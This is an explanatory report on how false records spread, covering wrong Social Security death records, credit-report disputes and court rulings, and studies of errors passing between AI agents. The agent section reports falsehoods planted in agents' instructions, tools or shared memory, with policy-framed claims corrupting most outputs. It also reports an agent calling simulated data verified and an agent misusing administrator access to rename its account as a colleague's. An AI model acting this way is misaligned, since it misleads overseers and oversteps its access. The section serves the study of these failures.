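Outside credit reporting, a false death record in the US can reach many institutions. The Social Security Administration (SSA) records deaths in the Numident, its database of everyone with a Social Security number, and extracts from it a Death Master File that other agencies, banks and identity-checking companies use. In 2025 SSA posted 5.6 million deaths and found that 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, were wrong, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). From 2020 to 2024, 24,219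 living people who received benefits had at least one false death record.

The error rate seems to have fallen, but the number of errors has not. The Social Security Advisory Board's *Social Security and the Death Master File* (2019) gives a rate of about a third of 1% on 2.9 million reports a year, and 7,300 to 11,800 corrections a year from 2011 to 2017. The 2025 total may include many old deaths, since SSA has recently added 17 million missing dates of death to its files. Including them would lower the rate even if current reports were no more accurate. All these figures leave out errors that nobody has found.

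The Advisory Board describes a hypothetical Medicare patient, Mary. A Medicare employee misreads the date she left hospital as the date she died. Medicare reports the false death to SSA, which posts it without proof and suspends her benefits. The identifying details are Mary's, so matching them against the Numident doesn't reveal the error. Errors can also begin with a real death, when an SSA employee types the wrong Social Security number and records a living person as dead. State electronic systems, which supplied about 70% of death reports in 2019, check the name and number before posting. That check should catch many mistyped numbers, but it would miss an error like the one in Mary's case, where the name and number are correct.

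SSA sends out weekly and monthly updates to its death file, which banks, insurers, credit bureaus and state tax authorities check against their own records, according to Kiplinger's *What Happens When Social Security Thinks You're Dead?* Users of the file must agree to rules meant to protect living people, but the Advisory Board found that some users break these rules. Some errors should be easy to notice, because NCLC says credit bureaus label people as dead whose credit cards still show regular activity and payments.

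A false death record can also create real debts. WSOC-TV's *Woman loses benefits after Social Security mistakenly declares her dead* (2026) reports on an Atlanta woman recovering from congestive heart failure who lost benefits and ran up tens of thousands of dollars in medical bills. If she couldn't pay, a collector could accurately report a debt that she owed only because of Social Security's mistake.

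When the Advisory Board asked SSA why living people were recorded as dead, SSA replied that the precise reasons were unknown. For the 2026 audit, the Inspector General examined a random sample of 175 corrected cases. In 78 of them, staff had not documented why SSA had recorded the death, removed it, or both, and 61 of those had no entry on the screen meant for this evidence. Without those explanations, SSA can't identify the common causes. If SSA receives another false death report for the same person, the employee handling it may have no record of what went wrong the first time.

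## What experiments show about errors passing between AI agents

The Social Security Administration often can't tell how a false death record began. Researchers who study AI agents avoid that problem by planting an error and following it from one agent to the next. In their 2026 experiments, later agents corrected some errors, but other errors reached every agent in a team. Whether an error gets corrected seems to depend largely on whether a later agent has its own way to check the facts.

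### The hallucination snowball

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tracked planted false numbers through a team of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. The Researcher copied figures from company filings. The Analyst used them to calculate growth rates and ratios, the Writer turned the results into a few hundred words of prose, and the Reviewer checked that prose for contradictions. Each agent after the Researcher saw only the previous agent's text, so none of them could check a number against the filings.

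The team worked on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about real filings, each with a known answer. As soon as the Researcher finished, a program changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in all, moving dollar amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In the paper's Boeing example, the program changes the cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the false figure, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and the Reviewer approves the text because it is internally consistent.

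Two checkers then looked for the errors in each agent's output. GPT-4o judged which claims looked suspicious without seeing the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output checked | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

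Some of this fall probably happened because the false numbers had dropped out of the text. When Singh and Pawar ran the team on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks, 92.2% of the false numbers remained after the Analyst, 65.9% after the Writer and 60.7% in the final report. A number that the Writer leaves out may still do harm if the report keeps a growth rate calculated from it.

Singh and Pawar also tested a check at each of the three handovers, which they call a gate. Each gate compared the numbers with the correct values and attached corrections for the next agent. The share of errors that escaped was 24.6% at the first gate, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. If the gates worked independently, the chance of an error escaping all three would be

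0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%.

In the experiment, 16.2% of the false numbers remained in the final reports. Singh and Pawar attribute this to rounding and format changes, such as "71.2B" for "$71.2 billion", which the gates sometimes failed to match.

The more basic problem with the multiplication is that the gates were far from independent. Together they caught 266 of the 346 errors, so 23.1% escaped all three, more than twice the predicted share. The first gate alone caught 261. Of the 85 errors it missed, the other two caught only five, whereas independent gates would have caught about 48. The later gates mostly flagged errors that the first had already flagged, so repeating the same kind of check added very little.

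When the only check came after the Reviewer, 58.4% of the errors remained, barely fewer than with no check. The design made this almost inevitable, because no later agent could act on what the check found. The experiment is good evidence for checking while the text can still be changed, but it does not show how well a final check would work if it could send a report back.

All the gates also had access to the correct answers. Ana's lender has a similar reference in its signed loan contracts and could have compared the new joint-borrower field with them before sending its May batch. The bureau, the landlord and the insurer have no such document.

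### How a falsehood becomes a consensus

Agents don't always work in a line. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe a team as a graph with an arrow from one agent to another whenever the second reads the first's output. They follow one false claim through rounds of work. An agent has adopted the claim if it states it or relies on it. If *sᵢ(t)* is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, then

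*sᵢ(t+1)* = (1 − *δ*) *sᵢ(t)* + (1 − *sᵢ(t)*) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β sⱼ(t)*)]

where the product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. Here *β* is the chance that an agent passes the claim to a given reader in one round, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops a claim it has adopted. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

For teams in which agents broadcast to one another, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37, which means that an agent that reads one colleague who holds the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it in the next round. If it reads three such colleagues, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%, even if all three got the claim from the same place. The model therefore includes the double counting that makes one fraud report look like three.

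When few agents hold the claim, the model predicts it will spread if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ* (the spectral radius) measures how densely the arrows connect the team. If every agent reads *k* others, *ρ* equals *k*. In a team of four who all read one another, *ρ* would be 3 and *βρ* would be 1.11, far above the estimated *δ* of 0.025.

This test can miss a danger in strictly one-way chains, where *ρ* is zero. It predicts no growth in such a chain, but a claim can still pass from the first agent to the last. Information about Ana's loan took that kind of route, from lender to bureau to landlord. Xie and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic, not a calibrated forecast.

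They also tested six widely used toolkits for building agent teams by writing a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six toolkits, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. When a correction arrived at step 2, an average of one round of work already contained the falsehood, compared with 3.9 rounds when it arrived at step 6.

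In the two toolkits where a manager agent coordinates workers, a falsehood planted with the manager had an infection rate of 100%, while one planted with a worker had a rate of 15.9% in one toolkit and 9.7% in the other. A credit bureau is at the centre of its network, like a manager, but it may not protect the network in the same way. The managers seem to have passed on few of their workers' errors, whereas a bureau passes on most of what furnishers send if the format is right.

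A false claim was also more likely to corrupt the team's work when it looked official. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. It rarely affected the final product, except on one toolkit's maths tasks, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When they presented the claim as company policy, it corrupted 85 to 100% of final products in five toolkits and 32 to 52% in the sixth. Daniel's remark about Ana may have gained authority in the same way when the servicing agent turned it into a coded field.

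Teams of AI agents sometimes complete their tasks even when many of the agents adopt a falsehood. Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted plausible falsehoods in 108 realistic tasks through an agent's instructions, its tools or a database the whole team shared. The teams' success rate fell sharply, from 87.5% to 67.7%, but they still completed most of the tasks.

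### Mistakes that agents made themselves

Planted errors may behave differently from the mistakes agents make on their own. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs, mostly of agent teams answering research questions, from two public collections. Claude, an AI model, read the log of each run and recorded the earliest mistake that led to the failure, each point where agents reused that mistake, and the point where the failure became visible.

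The median mistake passed through five recorded steps (range two to eight) before it became visible. Typically, an agent recorded a false belief in its notes and then sent it to a colleague, who acted on it. Most mistakes entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error.

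Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so that last result can't show how often agents catch their errors. If a team had fully repaired its mistake, the run would probably have succeeded and would not be in the sample. The study also relies on an AI model, Claude, to interpret the logs. For 88 of the runs, people had separately marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 52 of those, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the one people had marked.

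In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system. Wang and colleagues describe a run from another collection in which an agent did make such a change. The agent was working in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Nobody restored the account's name, so anyone who used the chat directory afterwards would have found the agent's account listed under Turner's name.

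### When agents correct one another

Passing work to another agent can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) asked teams of two or three models to write about ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the question and all the earlier answers. After 500 runs, the researchers split each answer into single claims and used a list of reference facts and an AI judge to give the answer an error score between 0 and 1. In teams of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last.

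They also tracked each claim from one answer to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of them and made another 19.4% less wrong. It left 21.3% just as false and made 7.3% worse. Most of the rest were deletions, but in 3.8% of cases the next model damaged or removed a claim that had been true. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the error score improved. The error score also counts a claim as unsupported if nothing on the reference list resembles it, so a model can improve its score by leaving out true details that the list lacks.

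The order of the models explains part of the improvement. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for first answers to six decimal places, and Llama 3's matches the average for third answers. GPT-5.3 must therefore always have gone first in the main runs and Llama 3 third, which makes it hard to separate the effect of another round from the effect of a different model. When the researchers varied the order, teams that ended with Llama 3 scored 0.263 and 0.271, and teams that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. All four scores are better (lower) than the study's 0.417 for a model working alone.

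The topics probably also helped. A model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis from what it learned in training, but it can't tell from its training whether Ana signed a loan. In that respect, her case is closer to the snowball study, where the later agents had no access to the filings.

Another experiment shows that attempts at correction can also introduce errors. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) had two small, older models answer multiple-choice questions, read each other's reasoning and then answer again. On cybersecurity questions, one model, Phi-3, corrected 20 of its 23 wrong answers and changed only one of its 35 right answers to a wrong one. On networking questions, the other model, Gemma-2, corrected five wrong answers but changed six right answers to wrong ones.

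Gemma-2 began with 89 right answers and nine wrong ones. It corrected more than half of the wrong answers and made less than 7% of the right ones wrong, but it ended up slightly worse because it had started with so many more right answers. Most shared records are also correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are false, and an agent reviews them all with Gemma-2's success rates. It would correct about 56 false records and make about 667 true ones false, leaving about 710 false. Quiz results don't predict how well an agent would review loan files, but any reviewer of mostly accurate records must very rarely change a true one.

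### Repeating a mistake or reporting it

Agents often quote another agent's mistake to dispute it. For example, a planning agent might write that the booking record lists Lisbon although the customers asked for Barcelona. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) found that an automated judge had counted sentences like this as errors, even though they don't endorse the mistake. The paper withdrew an earlier claim that sharing messages spreads false information.

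The experiment used a planner, a booking agent and an advisor to plan a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent's full output went to the other two. An AI judge had a list of six true facts and flagged any statement that conflicted with one. The average share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them. Rodrigues at first took this to mean that the booking agent's mistake had contaminated the others.

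Rodrigues then had AI models from three companies reread 1,832 saved outputs from this and related trials. For each fact, they recorded whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to another source, gave a correct value or left the fact out. Mentions of wrong values are the sum of assertions and attributions, so the change in mentions splits the same way:

+0.1996 (mentions) = −0.0208 (assertions) + 0.2204 (attributions).

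The entire increase came from agents reporting somebody else's mistake. With messages switched on, the planner and advisor produced 50 of the outputs. They attributed the wrong city to another source in 49 of them and gave the right city in the other. The small fall in assertions could have been due to chance.

New trials in November 2026 gave less clear results. With 40 trials in each condition, messages reduced assertions of wrong values by 0.051 if two AI judges had to agree, but increased them by 0.016 if one judge was enough. In a smaller test that used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in all three roles, the rate of these assertions fell from 0.156 to 0.018 according to one judge, and a second judge also found a large fall. No person has yet checked any of the judges' labels. Attributions still rose when Rodrigues removed the invitations to point out conflicts from the agents' instructions.

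Other studies may overcount in the same way. A program that searches reports for a false number, as in the snowball study, can't distinguish reports that accept the number from reports that reject it. Jamshidi and colleagues' AI judge sorted claims into five categories, but had no category for claims that a model was only reporting. Xie and colleagues left explicit rejections out of their counts, so their finding that whole teams adopted a falsehood is less open to this objection.

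Attribution would not help Ana much. The landlord's agent could quote its source accurately, writing "the lender reports an unpaid loan", and still refuse her because of a false claim.

### Beyond a single team

In nearly all of these experiments, one team of agents works on one task, and the researchers can read a log of every message. A lender, a bureau and a landlord, by contrast, keep separate systems and can't search each other's logs. The agents in a test team also share a goal, while the landlord's agent has little reason to check whether Ana's lender made a mistake.

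Most of the tests also end when the task does, but records remain for other agents to read. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes two effects of an error in an agent's stored memory. Propagation means the error changes what the agent does. Reproduction means the agent then writes the error's influence into a new memory, where it can outlast the original. The landlord's summary of Ana is an example of reproduction because "ignores creditor" would stay in the database even if the lender deleted its note.

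Research on memory that several agents share comes closer to Ana's situation. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests whether a shared memory store retires outdated entries when new ones contradict them, and whether users can trace an entry to its origin. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a corrupt entry can spread through a shared store faster than safety checks on each agent can contain it, because every agent trusts the store. But a store that one operator governs is simpler than a network of companies with their own databases and rules.

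The experiments also can't be used to estimate how many people such errors would harm. Because researchers planted the errors, the results show how likely an error is to survive, but not how often agents make one. Suppose 60.7% of false claims survive, as in the snowball study without checks. If agents write a false claim about one person in 100, about 61 people in every 10,000 would be left with a surviving error, compared with fewer than one if agents write a false claim about one person in 10,000. Nobody has measured how often agents make errors when they write records about real people, or how many of the surviving errors would be material.

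Finally, the false claims in these experiments concern company accounts, travel plans and quiz answers, so there is no record subject who, like Ana, knows that the record is wrong and can object. A closer test would give a lender, a bureau and several landlords separate databases, plant one false loan record, and let the person it names file a dispute.

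## How a disputed record is investigated

After the landlord turns her down, Ana gets her file from the credit bureau and finds Daniel's loan in it. She writes to the bureau that she never signed for the loan and asks it to check the contract. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires the bureau to carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation" free of charge. But the bureau has no copy of the contract, so it will ask the lender whether the lender's own report was right.

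### From a letter to a code

The deadlines run from the day the bureau receives the dispute. If Ana's letter arrives on Monday 22 June, the bureau has until that Friday, five business days counting the Monday, to notify the lender. It has 30 days, until 21 July, to finish investigating. If Ana sends more relevant information during those 30 days, the bureau can take up to 15 extra days, unless it has already found that the entry is wrong or that nobody can verify it.

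The bureau may end the process early if it reasonably decides that a dispute is frivolous, for example because the consumer has given it too little to investigate. It must then explain why within five business days and say what information it needs. The bureau can also correct the file itself if the consumer's documents are convincing. The CFPB found that in 2011 the bureaus settled or rejected about 15% of account disputes themselves and sent the rest to furnishers through e-OSCAR, a web-based system the bureaus own.

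The statute requires the bureau's notice to include "all relevant information" from the consumer. According to the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) against Experian, e-OSCAR sends the furnisher a one-page form with the consumer's identifying details, the account as the bureau currently reports it, and a three-digit code for the type of dispute. Sometimes the bureau adds a short description. In 2012 there were 29 codes, including "Not his/hers", "Claims account closed" and "Not liable for account (i.e. ex-spouse, business)". The bureaus generally didn't forward consumers' documents then, but they can now attach them to the form.

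People have long argued over whether a code can carry all the relevant information. In the FTC and Federal Reserve Board's *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* (2006), the credit bureaus' trade association said it can, because most disputes come with no further evidence. Several furnishers called the codes vague, although most said they usually received enough information to investigate.

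The CFPB alleges that Experian also picks the wrong codes. People who had settled a debt for less than the full amount could not say so on Experian's online form, which told them to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then sent the lender a general code for disputes about an account's status, even though e-OSCAR had a code for settlements. Experian denies the CFPB's claims. The CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* case page says the court refused to dismiss the suit in October 2025 and the two sides are still gathering evidence.

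The choice of code could decide Ana's dispute. "Not his/hers" prompts the lender to check whether the name, birth date and Social Security number on the account are hers, and they are. The code for former spouses prompts the lender to check whether she is liable for the loan, which is what its agent got wrong.

### The reply and the duty to delete

The lender must investigate, review everything the bureau sent and reply before the bureau's 30 days run out. It returns the form, using a two-digit code to tell the bureau to keep, change or delete the entry. According to the CFPB's complaint, the bureau and the furnisher typically have no other contact during an investigation.

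The bureau must then change or delete anything that is inaccurate, incomplete or "cannot be verified". If the lender never replies, the bureau must remove the loan from Ana's file, even though no one has decided whether she signed for it. TransUnion told the FTC and the Federal Reserve Board that it automatically deleted disputed information after 28 days without an answer.

Ana should get the result and a revised report within five business days of the end of the investigation. If the loan is still there, she can add a statement to her file, which may be limited to 100 words if the bureau helps her write it. She can also ask how the bureau checked the entry. The bureau then has 15 days to describe its procedure and identify any furnisher it contacted, but the statute doesn't require it to show her the evidence, so she may learn that the lender "verified" the loan but not whether anyone looked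 at the contract.

A record can stay wrong even after a successful dispute if the correction isn't applied. The CFPB alleges that in the second half of 2020, Experian's software rejected some furnishers' attempts to remove a joint user from an account after a dispute. It also alleges that Experian's staff reviewed these cases by hand but still left the joint user in place, and that more than 1,700 files stayed wrong.

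### Three things that "verified" can mean

When asked about a disputed record, a source may repeat its claim, or it may do a file check, comparing the bureau's entry with the data in its own system. Someone may also do an evidence check, examining something that did not come from the disputed record, such as a signed contract, a bank's payment record or a court judgment. This evidence counts as independent if it would look different had the claim been false, even if the source holds it in its own archive.

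*Shelby Roberts v. Carter-Young, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets out a North Carolina tenant's allegations about how a debt collector handled her disputes. After Roberts moved out, her landlord billed her $791.14 for a new stove and other damage, but she says it never replaced the stove. The collector, Carter-Young, reported the debt to the credit bureaus. Each time the bureaus forwarded her dispute, she says, Carter-Young only asked the landlord to recertify the claim. The debt was removed from her file only after she sued the landlord and it agreed, in a settlement, to have Carter-Young report the claim as invalid.

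File checks seem to be more common. The CFPB found in 2012 that an employee of the furnisher typically looked up the disputed account in the company's electronic records and chose the reply that matched them. This catches some mistakes, but not the one in Ana's file:

| Where the error began | Source repeats its claim | File check | Evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's files are right, but it sent the bureau the wrong data | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
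| The bureau put a correct record in the wrong person's file | Misses it | Sometimes catches it | Catches it if the evidence identifies the borrower |
| The lender's own files are wrong | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if good evidence survives |

Suppose 100 people each dispute one record, and 40 of the records are false. In 15 of those 40 cases, the lender's files are right but it sent the wrong data. In the other 25, the files are wrong. If lenders only repeat what they sent, they will confirm all 100 records. If they check their files, they will find the 15 sending errors and confirm the other 85 records, of which 25, or 29%, are false. Only evidence from outside the files can reveal those 25 errors.

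If Ana's lender checked its file, it would confirm the loan whether or not she signed for it, so its reply shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether she did.

Searching more of the lender's files could make an error look confirmed. Wells Fargo told the FTC and the Federal Reserve Board that its investigations could cover loan documents, payment history, and servicing and collection notes. At Ana's lender, the same agent wrote both the joint-borrower field and the notes, so an investigator who read those but not the contract would find that they agreed.

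The bureaus' trade association says that credit repair companies, which charge people to remove negative information from their files, sometimes submit forged letters in which a lender appears to ask for a deletion. A bureau therefore has good reason to check whether a letter is real, but it can do so by asking the lender about the letter itself.

### Rebecca Sheppard's student loan

ProPublica reports that Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her former husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. The debt lowered her credit score by about 85 points and put at risk her plan to move with her disabled father into a more accessible home.

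Sheppard disputed the loan with the bureaus twice, then complained to the CFPB in June 2025. She had supplied documents showing that the debt belonged to her former husband. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, but none addressed the documents, so she could not tell whether anyone had examined them or whether the bureaus had just accepted a furnisher's answer.

In December she tried again by certified mail, this time enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager saying that she was not responsible for the debt. Such a letter should make an investigation easy, since a bureau can ask the manager whether it is genuine. TransUnion instead sent her a postcard saying that it did not believe she had sent the dispute. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

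TransUnion would not discuss her case, but said it can't change information without sufficient documentation and clear instructions from the consumer. The statutory duty to reinvestigate applies only if the dispute comes from the consumer, directly or through a company that resells reports. A bureau that wrongly decides someone else sent a letter can therefore stop before considering the evidence. ProPublica notes that the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus dismissed real complaints because their methods of spotting third parties were too broad.

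### What courts expect of an investigation

The statute requires a "reasonable" reinvestigation but does not define the word, so courts have had to decide how thoroughly bureaus and furnishers must investigate. The FTC and the Federal Reserve Board summarise the main early decisions.

In *Cushman v. TransUnion* (1997), a leading case on bureaus, the court held that a bureau could not rely on the creditor alone after a consumer had warned it of possible fraud. The court considered whether the bureau had reason to doubt its source, and weighed the cost of checking against the harm a false entry might do. In *Pinner v. Schmidt* (1986), a bureau acted unreasonably when it asked only the creditor's agent about a debt, because the consumer had told it that he was in a personal dispute with that agent. But in *Bagby v. Experian* (2006), the bureau had no duty to investigate independently, because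 the consumer had given it no evidence that the source was unreliable and the cost would have far outweighed the harm.

The furnisher case closest to Ana's is *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004). A woman told a credit card company that she was not jointly liable for an account. The company checked only its computer system, not documents such as the original application. A jury found this investigation unreasonable, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

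*Malm v. Household Bank* (2004) had the opposite result. The consumer believed that the account belonged only to his former wife and that she had forged his signature, but the form the bank received contained little more than "Not his/hers". The court ruled that the bank had done enough by matching his personal details to its records and did not have to look at the card application. A furnisher's duty therefore depends partly on what the bureau passes on. Under *Johnson* and *Malm*, Ana would have a stronger claim if the lender received her whole letter than if it received only a code.

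### The argument over "legal" disputes

A bureau or furnisher may also argue that it has no duty to resolve a "legal" dispute, such as whether a consumer owes a debt. The National Consumer Law Center traces this argument to *Carvalho v. Equifax*, a 2010 appeals court decision, and says companies have since extended it to forgery and identity theft. In 2025, for example, the Fifth Circuit treated a woman's claim that a credit card debt came from identity theft as a challenge to the debt's legal validity, which no court had yet decided.

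The companies' best argument is that they are not courts and cannot compel witnesses to testify or settle unclear points of law. Carter-Young (2024) argued in its brief against Roberts that a duty to investigate every dispute would make the statute's words "accuracy" and "completeness" meaningless. Sarvadi, a lawyer for the bureaus' trade association in that case, writes with a co-author (2026) that the central question is whether a reasonable reinvestigation could have uncovered the error.

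Consumer advocates reply by pointing to the text of the law, which requires deletion when information "cannot be verified", not only when somebody proves it false. The NCLC argues that courts have reversed the burden of proof by making people show that they don't owe a debt instead of making the bureau show that the entry is verifiable.

These arguments partly address separate questions of how hard a company must look and what it must do if it still can't tell who is right. That companies aren't courts is a good reason to limit the search, but a much weaker reason to keep an entry the search couldn't confirm, because the statute already specifies what should happen to it. The companies do have a practical concern that people could erase real debts by making claims nobody can check. But Congress accepted that risk when it wrote the rule, and furnishers can reduce it by keeping their contracts.

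Recent rulings have mostly moved away from sorting disputes into legal and factual ones. In *Roberts*, the Fourth Circuit held in March 2025 that a person can sue over either kind if the error is "objectively and readily verifiable" by the furnisher. A claim that a debt was paid or never existed may meet that test. A claim of fraud or retaliation does not meet it if the furnisher would have to judge people's motives. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the furnisher, Carter-Young, had investigated reasonably.

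Three months later, the Third Circuit reversed a ruling in Nissan's favor. Nissan had reported customers for not paying a fee at the end of a car lease (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The customers said they had returned the car on time and the contract did not allow the fee. Nissan had argued that the dispute was a legal question.

The new test can still exclude many disputes about whether a debt is valid. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Virginia Federal District Court Confirms FCRA Doesn't Reach Legal Disputes* (2026) describes a case in which a court bound by *Roberts* applied the test and found that the FCRA did not cover a dispute over whether a bank could enforce a loan. The Seventh Circuit still requires a factual error in suits against bureaus. Orrick's *Seventh Circuit affirms dismissal of FCRA claim over reported mortgage debt* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a woman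 who gave up her home to her lender and then completed a bankruptcy. Her report showed both events but still listed a mortgage balance of $145,952. In July 2026 the court ruled that she had not identified a factual inaccuracy.

The same month, the Tenth Circuit decided *Ward v. National Credit Systems*. Ward said that an identity thief was responsible for a rental debt in his name. The collector could not confirm his claim, so it concluded that the debt was accurate and kept reporting it (Tenth Circuit, 2026). A jury awarded Ward $500,000 for emotional distress, but the appeals court reversed the verdict because his dispute was not objectively and readily verifiable (Orrick, *Tenth Circuit reverses FCRA verdict, holds identity-theft dispute not objectively verifiable*, 2026).

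The collector's reasoning, as the court summarises it, puts the burden on Ward, where the advocates say it shouldn't be. Failing to confirm Ward's objection is different from confirming the debt. The law firm McGuireWoods thinks the ruling helps furnishers when a court could side with the consumer only by believing the consumer's account over objective evidence. A collector with such evidence has a better reason to keep the entry than its failure to confirm the consumer's account. McGuireWoods adds that judges, not juries, now decide whether a dispute is verifiable, and that the Second, Fourth, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits use the same test.

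*Ward* binds federal courts in Colorado, where Sheppard lives. The case concerned a furnisher and she has sued the bureaus, but her letter from the loan's manager could still satisfy its test. Ana's dispute should satisfy it too, because her lender can see from the contract that only Daniel signed. If Daniel had forged her signature, the contract would seem to confirm the loan, and she might need a court ruling before any bureau would remove the loan from her record. In 2020, a federal court in Florida dismissed a forgery claim as a legal dispute.

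### When an agent confirms its own record

Suppose Ana's lender has its servicing agent answer e-OSCAR forms. The agent receives her dispute, finds her name in the joint-borrower field and replies within seconds that the loan is hers. The agent filled in that field itself in May, so the lender has only repeated its own claim, much as Roberts's landlord did when Carter-Young asked it to recertify the debt.

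Giving the dispute to a second agent helps only if that agent looks at different evidence. A newer model that reads the same field and note will probably reach the same answer, perhaps with a more convincing explanation.

The first agent could correct its own mistake if it had to open the signed contract for the disputed account. If it searches for any contract with Ana's signature, though, it will find the couple's earlier joint loan and take that as proof, so the check has to match the account number and date as well as the name.

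Agents could make evidence checks much cheaper, since software can retrieve a stored contract faster than an employee can. That might affect what courts consider a reasonable investigation. Under the *Cushman* test, a bureau can justify a limited investigation partly by the cost of a fuller one, and this argument weakens if the fuller one takes seconds. Under *Johnson*, furnishers are already expected to consult the underlying documents in some cases.

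Some of what agents write, such as that Ana "ignores creditor", has no underlying document to check. That phrase is in the landlords' shared database, so her dispute with the credit bureau does not cover it. If it were in her credit file and she disputed it, the bureau would have to delete it unless someone could verify it.

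## How disputes end, and what changes when they arrive in millions

If the lender confirms Daniel's loan as Ana's, she can dispute it with the bureau again or complain to the CFPB. The CFPB forwards complaints to the companies they name, which have up to 60 days to give a final answer. It also publishes how the companies closed them. No such record exists for the far more numerous disputes that people send straight to a bureau.

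### What happens to direct disputes

The best figures on direct disputes are in Clyburn (2022), a letter to the CFPB from the chairman of a House subcommittee that obtained them from the three national bureaus. Consumers disputed about 112 million items in 2021, and a single dispute often covered several.

| Outcome for disputed items, 2021 | Equifax | Experian | TransUnion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau confirmed the item as reported | 52.9% | 35.3% | 50.6% |
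| Bureau updated the disputed information | 42.2% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Bureau deleted the disputed information | 5.0% | 4.8% | 23.5% |
| Bureau updated only other information | – | 12.2% | – |

An update doesn't always correct an error; Experian told the subcommittee that an update might just add a recent payment. The share of items that a bureau corrected or removed is therefore between its share of deletions and its share of deletions plus updates: 5% to 47% at Equifax, 5% to 52% at Experian and 24% to 49% at TransUnion. The FTC found that four in five people who disputed saw some change, but this doesn't narrow the ranges because it includes people who had only one item changed.

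The table also leaves out disputes that the bureaus discarded without investigation because they suspected that an unauthorised third party had sent them. The subcommittee put these at 13.8 million or more from 2019 to 2021. That total includes an estimate of about 5.7 million for Equifax. The estimate seems to come from applying the company's figure for suspect mail (12%) to all its disputes, including those made online or by phone. TransUnion counted 8.1 million in 2020 and 2021. Experian kept no count.

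### Complaints and relief, 2019 to 2022

Complaints to the CFPB on all subjects rose from about 352,000 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, 1.66 million in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Of the 2025 complaints, 88% concerned credit or other consumer reports, and 5.1 million were about the three credit bureaus. The number of people who complained is smaller, since one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session.

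A company closes a complaint "with relief" when it says it has done something for the consumer, which at a credit bureau usually means changing the credit report. The bureaus reported relief in nearly 25% of complaints in 2019 and less than 2% in 2021, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Clyburn gives 4.1% for 2021, probably for a different set of complaints.

Part of this collapse came from a change in reporting. In 2020 and 2021 the bureaus answered most complaints with one of two form letters. Equifax and TransUnion often wrote that they would handle the complaint as a dispute, and then did not tell the CFPB how it ended. Clyburn shows that Equifax later updated or deleted about 35% of the items in such complaints in 2021. Experian and TransUnion more often wrote that they suspected a third party was involved and would not respond to the complaint.

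The bureaus changed course around the time the CFPB criticised these practices in January 2022. That year TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half, while Equifax still reported almost none. To find out why, the CFPB examined complaints from July 2022 in which a consumer had sent the same text and attachments to all three bureaus on the same day. TransUnion reported relief in 45% of these complaints and Experian in 29%, but Equifax did so in 53 of 8,693. Yet a keyword search found words such as "update" or "delete" in 4,415 of Equifax's replies. The search also counted phrases like "not on file", which don't necessarily mean that anything changed, but Equifax's label plainly did not match what it was telling consumers.

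### Two accounts of 2025

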